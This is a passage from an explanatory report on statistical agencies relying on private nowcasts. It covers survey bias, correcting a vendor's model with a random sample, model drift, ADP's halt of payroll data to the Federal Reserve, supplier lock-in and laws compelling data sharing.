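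The US Census Bureau runs the Household Pulse survey, so public ownership does not protect against this error. The survey also started with a random selection, but the Census Bureau could only invite the roughly 81 percent of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. About a million invitations produced roughly 75,000 answers. The formula also applies to the official jobs survey, with $f$ as the response rate. At a response rate of 42 percent, the same $\rho$ would cause an error about 40 percent smaller than it would for a payroll company covering a fifth of workers. The official survey's advantage isn't huge unless its $\rho$ is also smaller.

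In *Big data, big problems* (2021), researchers defending the Facebook survey agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it to detect trends quickly and in small areas. They estimated that, for decisions such as where to send resources, its effective sample size was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. They also objected that the formula doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias, such as those from badly worded questions.

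The defence has some merit, because a constant bias cancels out when one month is subtracted from another. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A drifting bias would be especially harmful in a monthly jobs figure, because the headline number is the change from the previous month.

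Two of three other small surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure, so being small doesn't make a survey accurate. Only the question about vaccination had a benchmark. The two large surveys' estimates of willingness to be vaccinated differed by 8.5 points on average across states, with no benchmark to show which was closer.

### Correcting a secret model with a random sample

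A random sample can do more than expose a biased model. It can correct one without anyone seeing the code. Survey statisticians published the method in 1976 as the difference estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}}+\big(\bar y_s-\bar{\hat y}_s\big)$$

Here $\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}}$ is the vendor's average prediction for all the firms in the economy. The agency draws a random sample $s$ of them, in which $\bar y_s$ is the real average and $\bar{\hat y}_s$ is the average of the vendor's predictions. Here is an invented example that treats all firms as the same size:

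1. The vendor predicts growth for every firm, and its predictions average 1.0 percent.
2. The agency picks 2,500 firms at random and asks each how much it really grew.
3. It subtracts the vendor's prediction from each answer. On average, the truth is 0.4 points lower.
4. It adds that difference to the vendor's average, which gives 0.6 percent.

The result is more precise than the sample alone because the agency only has to estimate the model's average error. If growth has a standard deviation of 15 points across firms, and the model's prediction errors have one of 5, the standard errors are

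$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{2500}}=0.3\ \text{(sample alone)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5}{\sqrt{2500}}=0.1\ \text{(corrected model)}$$

Without the model, the agency would need 22,500 firms to get a standard error of 0.1. The correction also reveals the vendor's error. Suppose the sampled firms grew 0.7 percent on average. The sample alone gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 1.3, which includes the vendor's figure of 1.0. The corrected interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and excludes it.

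In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended this idea from averages to medians, regressions and other quantities, and made it popular in machine learning. They acknowledge that their formula for an average is the difference estimator, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) explains the connection in detail. In all seven real problems they tested, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer. With the correction, they needed fewer true values than usual, such as 177 instead of 282 in a study of incomes and 5,569 instead of 6,653 in one of health insurance. These savings are much smaller than the ninefold saving in the invented example.

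A poor model can even do harm. If the vendor's errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, the corrected figure would have a standard error of 0.4, worse than the sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\theta_\beta=\bar y_s+\beta\,\big(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}}-\bar{\hat y}_s\big)$$

The first term is the sample's real average, and the bracket is the average prediction for all firms minus the average for the sampled firms. In the example, the predictions average 1.0 for all firms and 1.1 for the sample, so the estimate is $0.7+\beta(1.0-1.1)$. A $\beta$ of 1 gives 0.6, as before, and a $\beta$ of 0 leaves out the vendor's predictions and gives 0.7. The data determine the best value, which is close to 0 if the predictions are useless. Survey statisticians have long used a similar weight.

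### What the correction requires

The vendor has to predict growth for every firm, or at least for a large random selection, not just for its clients. Flexible models generally need information on every unit in the population, as *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) explains. This seriously limits a payroll company. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for the fifth of firms that are its clients, but 14 points for the rest, about which it knows little more than size and industry. The standard deviation across all firms is then about 12.5 points, and the standard error falls only from 0.3 to 0.25.

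The model must also not have learned from the sample. A model that had memorised the answers of the 2,500 firms would predict them perfectly, so the correction would be zero, the standard error would appear to be zero, and the estimate would stay at 1.0 percent. Statisticians who fit their own model avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the sample into parts, fit the model on all but one, predict the part they left out, and repeat until they have predicted every part. An agency can't do that with a model it can't see, but it can require the vendor to hand over its predictions before the agency chooses the sample. The vendor must use the same version of the model for every firm, because an update halfway through would spoil the correction.

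The sample has to represent the same population as the predictions. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the method had no general way to handle a sample that differs from the population, and proposes one. If half the sampled firms don't reply, the correction may be biased, as in any survey. The bias could be smaller, though, because it now depends on whether nonresponse is correlated with the model's errors, which vary less than growth itself. If the standard deviation is 5 for the errors and 15 for growth, the same correlation $\rho$ would cause a third of the bias.

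The most awkward requirement is time, because the agency can't correct this month's figure until it has this month's survey answers. Waiting for them gives up much of the speed that made the nowcast attractive. The agency could apply last month's correction instead, but that assumes the model's error hasn't changed, and Google Flu Trends' error did change. A smaller sample would help, since it is easier to collect answers from 2,500 firms than from 119,000 employers.

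An agency could buy predictions from a model it has never inspected and still publish a figure with a valid margin of error, provided it also surveyed a random sample. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025), written by official statisticians, describes the same approach, in which any algorithm may produce the estimate and random sampling is used to measure its error. A good model would let the agency survey fewer firms, but with no sample at all the agency could not correct the model's errors. For opinion surveys, the predictions could come from synthetic respondents, but a random sample of people would still have to answer the questions.

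### What quality frameworks ask for

The quality framework for statistical algorithms in UNECE's report has five criteria: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. Meeting the accuracy criterion includes publishing an estimate of uncertainty with every figure. When the model is secret, a random audit is the most dependable way to estimate that uncertainty.

Explainability means that people can understand how a prediction depends on the inputs. UNECE gives the example of a system for predicting the risk of pneumonia from X-ray images, which had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for the sickest patients, so the predictions were good for the wrong reason. Some ways of finding such problems don't require the code. An agency could change one input and see how the prediction moves, or shuffle an input's values among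 firms and see how much worse the predictions get. The vendor would only have to let the agency run inputs through the model and see the predictions.

Reproducibility is much harder to achieve when a vendor shares nothing. For methods reproducibility, UNECE's minimum is to share the datasets, code and related software, or to have someone independent repeat the work in-house. UNECE also wants offices to document the outcome and, where possible, publish it with the statistics. For inferential reproducibility, statisticians should try a few other suitable algorithms and see whether the results agree.

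In this framework, timeliness includes the time needed to build and retrain a system as well as the delay before publication. Cost effectiveness is accuracy per unit of cost, so a fair comparison with a survey would add the cost of the audit sample to the vendor's fee.

These criteria are recommendations, and offices decide how strictly to apply them. According to a conference abstract from ENBIS, a European network for business and industrial statistics, Germany's official statisticians have defined six quality dimensions for machine learning, including robustness, with guidelines for measuring compliance. They intend to turn these into a binding standard.

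## What happens to a nowcast if the survey behind it is cut?

An agency that buys a good nowcast will be tempted to save money by shrinking its own survey. It would then lose the random sample it needs to correct the vendor's errors. The vendor would also be worse off, because private estimates of jobs and prices use official figures at several points.

### What private estimates take from official ones

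On 1 October 2025, the first day of the shutdown, ADP reported that private employers had shed 32,000 jobs in September. It would have reported a gain of 11,000 if it had not just realigned its estimates with official data, the 2024 tax records that the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles. The realignment lowered the September figure by 43,000, according to ADP (2025). ADP also revised August from a gain of 54,000 to a loss of 3,000.

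ADP uses this tax count both to weight its clients and to correct for their faster growth, according to Richardson's *Jobs and data*. Tim Decker, in *Bias in data*, shows how the growth correction works. (Tim Decker designed ADP's report and is not the Fed economist Ryan Decker.) ADP fits a straight line,

$$y=mx+b$$

where $x$ is employment at ADP's clients and $y$ is the tax count. When Tim Decker fitted one line to manufacturing data for 2010 to 2019, it fitted those years well and 2020 to 2023 much worse. ADP therefore fits a new line for every year. The lines for past years never change, but the newest one moves as data arrive. If the tax count stopped, ADP would have to keep using the last line, and the 2010–2019 test shows what tends to happen then. Tim Decker recommends the method only where "a largely bias-free reference series" exists.

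Even gaps in the tax count affect ADP. The release for March 2025 had an unusual number of missing or withheld values for firm size, so ADP had to benchmark in less detail than before. Its seasonal factors look back over three years, and it recalculated its whole history at the coarser level to keep the series consistent, according to *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* (Richardson and Decker, 2026). ADP estimates the seasonal factors from its own weekly payrolls and does not copy the Bureau's.

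Other private estimates depend on official figures in different ways. Revelio takes some of its coverage rates from a Bureau survey, and LinkUp's method starts from the last official jobs figure. A nowcast fitted by regression depends on official figures most directly, because it is trained to predict past ones. If those figures are seasonally adjusted, the nowcast's estimates will reflect that adjustment.

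Private price indexes mostly borrow their spending weights. Truflation's version of the official index, for example, uses weights that the Bureau bases on its household spending survey. Truflation's main index has its own weights, but Truflation (2026) lists census data and expenditure surveys among the sources for them. The National Academies panel warned that an index loses credibility if people can't recognise their own spending in it.

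### How much of the agreement is built in

Brynjolfsson and Richardson describe both ADP's estimate and the Bureau's as nowcasts of the same tax count. The two series match at every benchmark, so their levels can't drift far apart, and close agreement between levels is little evidence that either is accurate. The Richmond Fed considers their monthly correlation of 0.8 unsurprising for the same reason, but benchmarking explains only part of it. A benchmark fixes the average monthly change over a year but not how the changes are spread across the months. Some of the correlation probably comes from the yearly averages, since monthly job gains shrank a great deal between 2022 and 2025 and benchmarks would make both series show it. The rest must come from the payroll records and the survey replies.

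The tax count may also depend on payroll companies. Tim Decker writes that companies such as ADP have historically submitted about 40 percent of its data on their clients' behalf. A mistake in how a payroll company records employment could therefore appear both in its own estimate and in the count meant to expose it.

Borrowing official weights matters less when the prices are collected independently, because the resulting index can still differ from the official one. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, found such a difference in Argentina. From October 2007 to March 2011, he collected prices every day from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He combined them using official category weights in every country except Venezuela. In Chile, yearly inflation averaged 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official figures for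 the same kinds of goods. In Argentina, it averaged 20.14 percent online and 8.38 percent officially.

The case against Argentina's inflation figures rested on other official statistics. Cavallo first had to show that prices on supermarket websites track inflation, which he did by matching them to the official indexes of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. If no country had had a trustworthy index, the 12-point gap between Argentina's online and official inflation rates might have reflected only one supermarket's pricing.

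### The argument in four steps

Some nowcasts may therefore weaken themselves by succeeding. The argument goes:

1. A model needs fresh true values, or nobody can tell when it has drifted.
2. Surveys and official counts supply those values.
3. A cheap and accurate nowcast weakens the case for paying for surveys and counts.
4. So a successful nowcast can destroy the thing that keeps it accurate.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but they are not equally convincing, and the second is true for only some figures.

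### Can anyone spot drift without true values?

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, has documented a clear case of drift. Every two years it asks about 10,000 companies with at least ten workers whether they have introduced new products or processes. Daas and van der Doef (*Using Website texts to detect Innovative Companies*, 2021) tried to get the answer from the companies' home pages instead. They labelled the websites of companies in the 2016 survey as innovative or not and fitted a model to predict the label from the words on the page.

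Several of their early methods scored over 90 percent accuracy, but the most useful "words" had only two letters, such as "nl" and "de". Many of these came from email addresses and links, apparently because innovative companies displayed more contact details. Daas and van der Doef excluded two-letter words and brought accuracy back up to 93 percent by adding information on which words tend to occur together.

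Within months, a model that used companies' websites to identify innovative companies was finding fewer and fewer of them. When refitted on new downloads of the same companies' websites, it was 76 percent accurate on pages collected six months after the originals and 63 percent accurate on pages collected after a year. Calling every company innovative would have been about 53 percent accurate on the original set. The main cause of the decline was that about 285 websites whose text had been essential to the model had gone offline.

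Daas and van der Doef noticed the problem without running a new survey, which seems to count against the first premise. But a good model's count of innovative companies would also fall if Dutch companies became less innovative. Daas and van der Doef could tell the difference because some of the websites belonged to companies that had answered the survey. To repair the model, they added 855 websites from start-ups and 20,000 others that had been classified and then checked by hand, about four times as many as the survey had supplied. Accuracy rose to 88 percent.

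Hand-checked websites also provide true values, so the premise still holds, but those values don't have to come from a survey. They are weaker than survey answers because a person reading a home page can judge whether the company looks innovative, while the survey asks what the company did.

After correcting for the model's known errors, Daas and van der Doef estimated that 19,276 Dutch companies with at least ten workers were innovative. The survey's estimate was 19,916, give or take 680. Someone looking to save money in 2021 could have concluded from this that the survey was no longer needed.

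Five years later the office tested whether the website scores could make the 2016 survey more precise, as they should if innovative companies had higher scores (Klingwort, van Berkel and van den Brakel, 2026, *Improving the sampling strategy for the Community Innovation Survey using machine learning*). The scores showed no relation to the survey's answers about innovation, and using them usually gave larger standard errors than using no extra information. Klingwort and colleagues suspect that the original model, which began with about 258,000 possible variables for 3,904 companies, was overfitted. They also scored the companies with a language model, which did no better, probably because they gave it word counts instead of sentences.

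As with synthetic respondents, a model's total can match the survey's even if its individual predictions are poor, so dropping a survey because of one match is risky. Klingwort and colleagues point out that an office would need new rounds of the survey to retrain such a model. They would rather keep the survey as the main source and use web data to improve it.

### How errors build up

In a monthly jobs figure, errors from drift accumulate because each level builds on the one before. If every month's change is wrong by the same amount $b$, the level is wrong by $nb$ after $n$ months. If the errors are instead independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the level is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

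| Months without a benchmark | Constant bias of 30,000 | Independent errors of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 87,000 |
| 12 | 360,000 | 173,000 |
| 60 | 1,800,000 | 387,000 |

A bias of 30,000 jobs a month is smaller than the random error in the first month, but the accumulated bias is larger by the third. After five years it has added or removed 1.8 million jobs, over 1 percent of all US jobs. A bias of that size is plausible. It is 0.02 percent of private employment, and ADP's correction for its clients' faster growth could easily be wrong by that much. Intuit's small-business index missed by about 680,000 jobs after eight years without adjustment, an average of only about 7,000 a month. The Bureau's own survey did far worse in the year to March 2025, when its benchmark correction came to about 72,000 jobs a month.

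The monthly survey would be slow to catch such a bias. Suppose a vendor's figure has both errors in the table, and an agency compares its monthly changes with those from the survey, which has a standard error of about 74,000. The gap between them varies by about 89,000 from month to month, so the 30,000 becomes statistically significant after roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{50^2+74^2}}{30}\right)^2\approx 34\ \text{months}$$

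Detecting the vendor's bias would take about 57 months if the agency halved its survey sample, and about 104 months, or nearly nine years, if it kept only a quarter. With the tax count, 11 months of data would be enough, because the count has little error of its own. These estimates assume that the survey is unbiased and that the vendor's bias stays constant, which favors the survey.

A real survey can get worse more abruptly than the square-root rule suggests. In July 2023 Britain's ONS ended a temporary boost to its Labour Force Survey sample, expecting a minimal effect. Replies fell by more than it had anticipated, and within a few months the results looked so implausible that it suspended their publication.

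### Can tax and benefit records supply the truth instead?

Defenders of private nowcasts can argue that governments already have accurate data in their tax and benefit files, even without a survey. For the number of US jobs, this is largely true. ADP takes its weights, growth correction and benchmark from the tax count and uses nothing from the monthly employer survey, so it could keep publishing as before if the Bureau cancelled that survey. Employers have to file the tax records for unemployment insurance, so the count doesn't depend on their willingness to answer a survey.

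The tax records reach the Bureau's own sampling list seven to nine months after the month they describe, according to Manning and Mance. ADP applied the benchmark for March 2025 with its January 2026 report, when it was ten months old, and it will be 21 months old by the December 2026 report. Over that period, the accumulated error from a bias of 30,000 jobs a month would grow from 300,000 to 630,000. Since January 2026 ADP has also updated its growth correction with each quarterly release, which should shorten the delay. The Bureau also has to compile the tax count with the same squeezed budget that pays for the surveys.

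The strongest evidence for relying on records comes from Britain, where the survey was probably wrong and the records right. According to *Get Britain's Stats Working* (2024), a report by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, the Labour Force Survey missed employment growth of more than a million workers between the end of 2019 and early 2024, or about 20,000 a month. The most likely reason is that working people became less willing to answer than people without jobs, even within the groups that the survey's weights balance, such as men in their early thirties who rent in London. A nowcast fitted to the survey in those years would have learned the same error.

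The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, now publishes its own monthly employment rate, based mainly on tax data. *Estimates of UK employment* (2026) puts the rate for people aged 16 to 64 at 74.9 percent in August 2026, compared with 75.4 percent in the survey for July to September. Tax records alone couldn't produce that figure. The population total used to calculate the rate comes from official estimates. Records of self-employment stop at the 2023–24 tax year, so the Resolution Foundation assumes no change since then. It takes the number of unpaid family workers from the survey. It also adds about 330,000 people whose work the tax office doesn't know about, a number chosen so that its total matches the survey's between 2016 and 2019.

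It also cannot estimate unemployment, because finding out who is looking for work is "only possible with survey data". Benefit claims are the nearest substitute. When ONS used them as a stopgap, it started from the survey's unemployment level for April to June 2023, adjusted it in line with the number of claimants, and got a rate of 4.2 percent for the three months to November. MNI's *UK Unemployment Revised Lower* reported that the rate was 3.9 percent when the reweighted survey came back, a difference of about 100,000 people.

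The new weights don't explain the difference, since in most periods they raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. ONS attributed the difference to several causes, including noise in the survey, so it isn't clear which figure was closer to the truth. The claimant count includes many people who have jobs, and it changes when the government changes the rules on who can claim. ONS intended to use it only for a short time. The employment estimates, based on payroll tax records, moved broadly in line with the survey's.

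Records are a good substitute for a survey when the law requires people to report what the survey measures. Few of the figures people care about meet that condition, as the table shows.

| Figure | Records that could supply the truth | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | Unemployment-insurance or payroll tax records | The newest months (US), self-employed people |
| Employment rate | Tax records plus population estimates | Recent self-employment, undeclared work |
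| Unemployment rate | Benefit claims | Jobseekers who don't claim |
| Consumer prices | No complete record | Most rents and services, and the spending weights |
| Innovation by companies | Research subsidies | Companies that didn't apply or qualify |
| Public opinion | None | Everything |

Subsidy records did better than websites in the Dutch test by Klingwort and colleagues, but they clearly improved only one of five figures, the amount companies spent on innovation.

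The second premise therefore holds for unemployment, prices and opinion. If an agency cut those surveys, it would have little else to check a nowcast against. The nowcast would not look any worse at first, because it would have been fitted to recent data and its published accuracy record would end with the survey.

### Do cheap nowcasts weaken the case for surveys?

The third premise is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics had already been nearly flat for years when ADP redesigned its report in 2022. Some people have drawn the opposite lesson from private data. After ADP stopped sharing its detailed records with the Federal Reserve, Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* argued that the episode showed why government data are essential. Cavallo co-founded PriceStats, a company that produces daily inflation figures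 from online prices. In 2025, he told an audience in the Cleveland Fed's *Conversations on Central Banking* that such data complement official price indexes and survey methods but do not replace them.

Pressure to cut a survey may come from inside statistical agencies more than from politicians. ONS reduced its Labour Force Survey sample in 2023 partly because it was also paying for a new version of the survey and had to balance its resources. The old survey failed before the new one was ready. ONS planned to switch in September 2024, but in November 2026 the old survey was still Britain's main source of official employment figures. The replacement was another survey, but an agency that had to pay for both a nowcast and a survey would also have to balance its resources.

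Some cuts would still be sensible, since an agency with a good model needs a smaller random sample. The danger is that an agency short of money will eliminate the sample entirely.

Vendors may resist cuts to the official data their products depend on, but not necessarily cuts to other surveys. ADP has good reason to want the tax count properly funded, but less reason to defend the monthly employer survey, which competes with its own report.

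## What happens when the supplier changes the terms, the data or the model?

An agency that keeps its survey intact can still lose its private data if the supplier stops sending it. In 2025, ADP stopped sending the Federal Reserve weekly payroll records, which it had supplied for at least seven years.

### ADP and the Federal Reserve

Powell (2019), in *Data-Dependent Monetary Policy in an Evolving Economy*, said the Fed and ADP had started working together "several years ago". ADP's records covered about 20 percent of private-sector workers and reached the Fed about a week after the event. Fed staff used them to build their own measure of employment, separate from the one ADP publishes. Powell illustrated its value with the first eight months of 2008, when the official monthly figures showed about 750,000 jobs lost and a later benchmark put the loss at about 1.5 million. He said the staff's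 measure would have been much closer to the benchmark. But that result was reconstructed years later, when the course of the recession was already known. April 2020 is better evidence, because the staff saw that collapse as it happened.

On 28 August 2025, Waller (2025) argued for an interest-rate cut in *Let's Get on With It*, noting in a footnote that the staff's measure had broadly agreed with the official figures for May to July and had kept weakening since. ADP stopped sending the records some time after that speech, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). The public found out on 21 October, when David Dayen reported it in The American Prospect, three weeks into the government shutdown and a week before the Fed's next interest-rate decision. Powell had written to ADP asking it to resume,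 and one person who knew of the letter detected a "whiff of desperation" in it.

ADP has never publicly explained its decision. Dayen's sources believed the company was unhappy that Waller had disclosed the arrangement, perhaps because its other clients hadn't known about it. This is the most popular explanation, but Powell had described the arrangement in much more detail six years earlier, and Nela Richardson of ADP pointed out on television on 1 October that the Fed had referred to the data in its minutes, "so it wasn't a secret". Some of Dayen's sources also thought the collaboration was only a few years old, so they may not have known its history well.

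The difference by 2025 was probably the attention the data feed was getting. Television presenters wanted to know what the Fed could see that they couldn't, which was awkward for a company whose clients expect discretion. Erica Groshen, the former Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner, suggested other motives for ending the feed in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* (Roytburg, 2025). Investors might have asked why ADP was giving the data away, the company might not have wanted to appear to be influencing interest rates, or it might have found a flaw in the data and wanted to fix it first. The last seems less likely, because ADP went on publishing its monthly report from the same payrolls.

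On 27 October, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked ADP's chief executive why the company had ended the Fed's access, whether the two were negotiating, and whether ADP could release the weekly data to everyone during the shutdown. The next day ADP announced a weekly public estimate. Richardson again declined to discuss the Fed, and told reporters she had been considering a weekly series since joining the company five years earlier (Pickert (2025), in *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*). A data product of this kind takes longer than a day to prepare, so the letter can't have prompted the weekly estimate, but the loss of the Fed's access might have.

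The public series is a poor replacement for what the Fed had. ADP (2025) publishes one national number each week, the average change in private jobs over four weeks, and leaves industry and regional detail for the monthly report. The first number, a gain of 14,250 jobs a week, came out 17 days after the period it covered, compared with about a week for the Fed's old records. Averaging also hides the newest week. According to ADP (2026), the average was 5,000 for the four weeks to 17 January and 6,500 for the four weeks to 24 January. The two periods share three weeks, so an outsider can calculate that

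$$x_{24\,\text{Jan}}-x_{27\,\text{Dec}}=4\times(6{,}500-5{,}000)=6{,}000$$

where $x$ is the number of jobs added in the week ending on that date. The newest week was better than the one four weeks before by 6,000 jobs, but these two averages don't reveal how many jobs either week added. If employers shed a million workers in one week, as some weeks of 2020 would have shown, the published average would at first contain only a quarter of the loss. Most important, the public can't switch from counting everyone on a client's books to counting only the people it paid, which is what made the records so useful in April 2020.

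The new series is an improvement for everyone except the Fed. ADP releases it to all users at the same moment, which is closer to the equal-access rule for official figures than the private supply to the central bank was. ADP was still publishing the series a year later, and ADP (2026) reported an average gain of 24,750 jobs a week for the four weeks to 26 September 2026. Neither ADP nor the Fed appears to have announced that the Fed's access has been restored.

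It is hard to judge how much the loss hurt the Fed. Powell said during the shutdown that private data worked better as a supplement to official figures than as "the main course", and the Fed still had ADP's monthly report. No official figure depended on the lost records, because the Fed only read the private data alongside the Bureau's (level 1). If the jobs report had depended on them, the Bureau would have had to find a new method within weeks, while most of its staff were on furlough.

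### Changes that are harder to see

Everyone involved knows when a supplier withdraws, but they may not notice a change in the contents of a file that still arrives in the same format and on the same day each month.

Some of these changes are deliberate. ADP announced both its 2022 redesign and the quarterly growth correction it introduced in 2026. But in its release of 10 February 2026, ADP explained the effect on the weekly series in one sentence, saying that the numbers now reflect the January benchmark. Anyone using the series in a model would have needed to know how much each past week's figure changed and why. Unlike an official agency, which has to explain its revisions, a company has no duty to publish that for a free product.

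Other changes happen without any decision about the data at all. A payroll company wants new clients, and its sales staff don't care whether those clients resemble the old ones. Suppose that its clients have always grown 0.15 points a month faster than other employers, and its statisticians subtract that amount. The company then launches a cheap service for start-ups, which grow 0.5 points faster than its older clients. When start-ups account for a tenth of the jobs on its books, the gap between its clients and other employers becomes

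$$0.9\times0.15+0.1\times(0.15+0.5)=0.20$$

The correction is now too small by 0.05 points, or about 67,000 private jobs a month in the United States, even though nobody has changed the code. The statisticians wouldn't learn of the error until the next tax records arrived, and at first they might mistake it for a stronger economy.

An agency that receives the individual records can check for this by calculating growth separately for clients that joined before and after some date and comparing the two. An agency that buys only the finished estimate has to ask the vendor to do it.

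Customers can cause the same trouble without the supplier doing anything, for example when spending is estimated from bank-card records. If shoppers paid cash for 10 percent of their spending last year and 9 percent this year, card spending would rise by a factor of 91/90, or 1.1 percent, even if total spending stayed the same. Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how much people still pay in cash, which they usually find out from a survey.

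### How lock-in builds up

An agency usually becomes locked in to a supplier through a series of choices that each look sensible, without deciding to depend on it.

The first is to shrink the survey. With rough numbers for the US jobs figure, a standard error of 74,000 for the survey and 80,000 for payroll records, and on the assumption that the two make unrelated errors, the choice looks like this:

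| Source of the monthly figure | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Full survey alone | 74,000 |
| Full survey and payroll records | 54,000 |
| Half the survey and payroll records | 64,000 |
| Half the survey, after the supplier leaves | 105,000 |

Once the agency has the payroll records, it can drop half the employers from its survey and still publish a more accurate figure than before. Users get a better statistic and the finance ministry saves money. But if the supplier withdraws, the figure is much less accurate than it was at the start (last row).

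Getting the lost half of the firms back is slow. According to Waller's August speech, about 95 percent of firms in the employer survey still reply by the final estimate, the same as a decade ago. That must refer to firms already taking part, since the overall response rate is only 42 percent. The share of newly selected firms that agree to start has fallen significantly since the pandemic. The Bureau is good at keeping firms but bad at recruiting new ones, so if it dismissed half of them, it couldn't easily replace them or the staff who telephone them.

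The agency then builds its methods around one supplier's file. Its software reads that company's industry codes, and its correction accounts for the ways that company's clients are unusual. None of this transfers to a rival payroll firm, whose clients are unusual in different ways. Estimating a new correction requires several years of the rival's records that are comparable from year to year.

Leaving a supplier also breaks the series. If the old supplier's estimates of job growth ran 30,000 a month higher than the new one's, growth over the next year would look 360,000 jobs weaker because of the switch, and users couldn't tell the difference from a real slowdown. Statisticians hate such breaks and will put up with a lot from a supplier to avoid one.

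By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier has the stronger hand. If the agency's own survey would cost $C$ a year, and leaving involves a one-off cost $S$ for hiring, recruiting and rebuilding, then for a contract of $T$ years the agency is better off staying at any yearly price up to

$$P_{\max}=C+\frac{S}{T}$$

Suppose an agency replaces a survey that costs $20 million a year with a five-year nowcast contract at $8 million a year, and that restarting the survey would cost $30 million. When the contract comes up for another five years, the supplier can charge up to 20 + 30/5 = $26 million a year before restarting the survey becomes cheaper. The agency saved $60 million over the first five years, but at that price it would pay $6 million a year more than the survey cost and be behind after 15 years.

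These numbers are invented, but they show that a purchase can be worthwhile despite lock-in. An agency that expects to need the data for only ten years would benefit from this contract even at the worst price, though official series usually run much longer. The supplier may also charge less than the worst price because it doesn't know the agency's costs or doesn't want a public quarrel with the government, and a rival would hold the price down.

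The formula also gives a reason to keep a skeleton survey. Suppose one costs $2 million a year and cuts the cost of restarting the full survey to $5 million. The agency would then leave if the supplier's price plus the cost of the skeleton survey exceeded 20 + 5/5 = $21 million a year, so its worst total cost at renewal is $21 million instead of $26 million. If the skeleton survey is a random sample, the agency could also use it to correct the supplier's errors.

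A supplier's leverage depends on how important the statistics that use its data are. Mexico's statistical office could drop its mood index when Twitter began charging for its data, but no government could drop its unemployment rate.

### Supplies that have lasted

Some arrangements have held up. The Australian Bureau of Statistics launched its Monthly Household Spending Indicator in February 2022, using mainly card transactions supplied by the country's large banks as grouped totals that don't identify customers. The Bureau later became confident enough to end its older monthly retail trade figures, last published in July 2025. This is a bigger step than the United States has taken with jobs data, because most of the input to a closely watched official series now comes from private sources.

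The arrangement is safer than the Fed's was for two reasons. Several banks contribute, so the Australian Bureau could keep producing the figures if it lost one, although with a break in the series. The Bureau has also had the legal power to require information from businesses since the Census and Statistics Act of 1905, and the banks cooperate knowing that it could compel them.

Indonesia's statistical office, BPS, has used phone records since October 2016 to count foreign visitors in border districts that have no immigration post. The data come from Telkomsel, the country's largest mobile operator, which counts foreign phones that connect to its masts there. Depending on a single supplier would normally be a risk, but Telkomsel belongs mostly to Telkom, a telecoms group the Indonesian state controls, so it seems very unlikely to stop supplying data as ADP did. Immigration records also cover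 most arrivals, so BPS would lose only part of its tourism figures if the phone data stopped.

Phone records can still change without anyone noticing. A visitor whose phone roams on a competitor's network doesn't appear in Telkomsel's count, so a new roaming agreement could raise or lower the tourist count even if the same number of people visited. Near a border, a phone can also connect to a mast in the next country while its owner stays at home.

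Neither case proves that private supply is usually stable, because people describe the arrangements that survived as models and more easily forget the ones that fell apart early. Both do suggest that supply lasts longer when the state has some hold over the company, through law or ownership. The Fed had no such hold over ADP, which gave it the data for free before the cut-off. Axios called supplying data a "side hustle" for such companies, done for publicity and goodwill. A company whose only reward is goodwill will stop supplying data when doing so threatens that goodwill.

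### Laws that compel companies to share

The obvious remedy is a legal right to the data. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, require all but small companies to provide information for its statistical work. In the European Union, Regulation 2024/3018 amended the 2009 law on European statistics and has been in force since December 2024. It lets national statistical offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, request data from private companies, which must provide them if the request meets the regulation's conditions.

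A legal power to require data changes a negotiation even if nobody uses it. ONS got its supermarket scanner data by agreement, but the retailers knew the law allowed ONS to require it. Such a power would also remove most of the price problem in the lock-in formula, because a company that must supply the data can't charge whatever the agency would pay to avoid leaving.

One problem is that an order can reach only the data a company has. It can't make a payroll firm keep its clients or a social network keep its users, and it can't make a company collect better data than its business needs. If a firm changes how it records part-time workers, it can comply fully with the order by sending the changed records. The British law requires public bodies, but not companies, to take account of a code of practice on changes to their data systems.

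A right to data is also different from a right to a model. Access to the data gives an office at level 2 what it needs, but an office that relies on a vendor's finished nowcast (level 3) would have only the inputs and might not have the staff to use them.

National laws also mostly stop at the border. A European office can put pressure on an American company that does business in Europe, but this would be slow when a monthly figure is due. The British and European legal powers belong to statistical offices, so a central bank in the Fed's position would have had to go through one.

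Privacy is the hardest limit. In 2022 Statistics Norway, the national statistical office, ordered the big grocery chains to hand over their till receipts. It planned to link them to households through card payments, which would have shown what different kinds of families buy without asking them to keep a diary. In 2023 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority banned the collection. It found that the Statistics Act was not a clear enough legal basis for such an intrusion into the lives of nearly the whole population.

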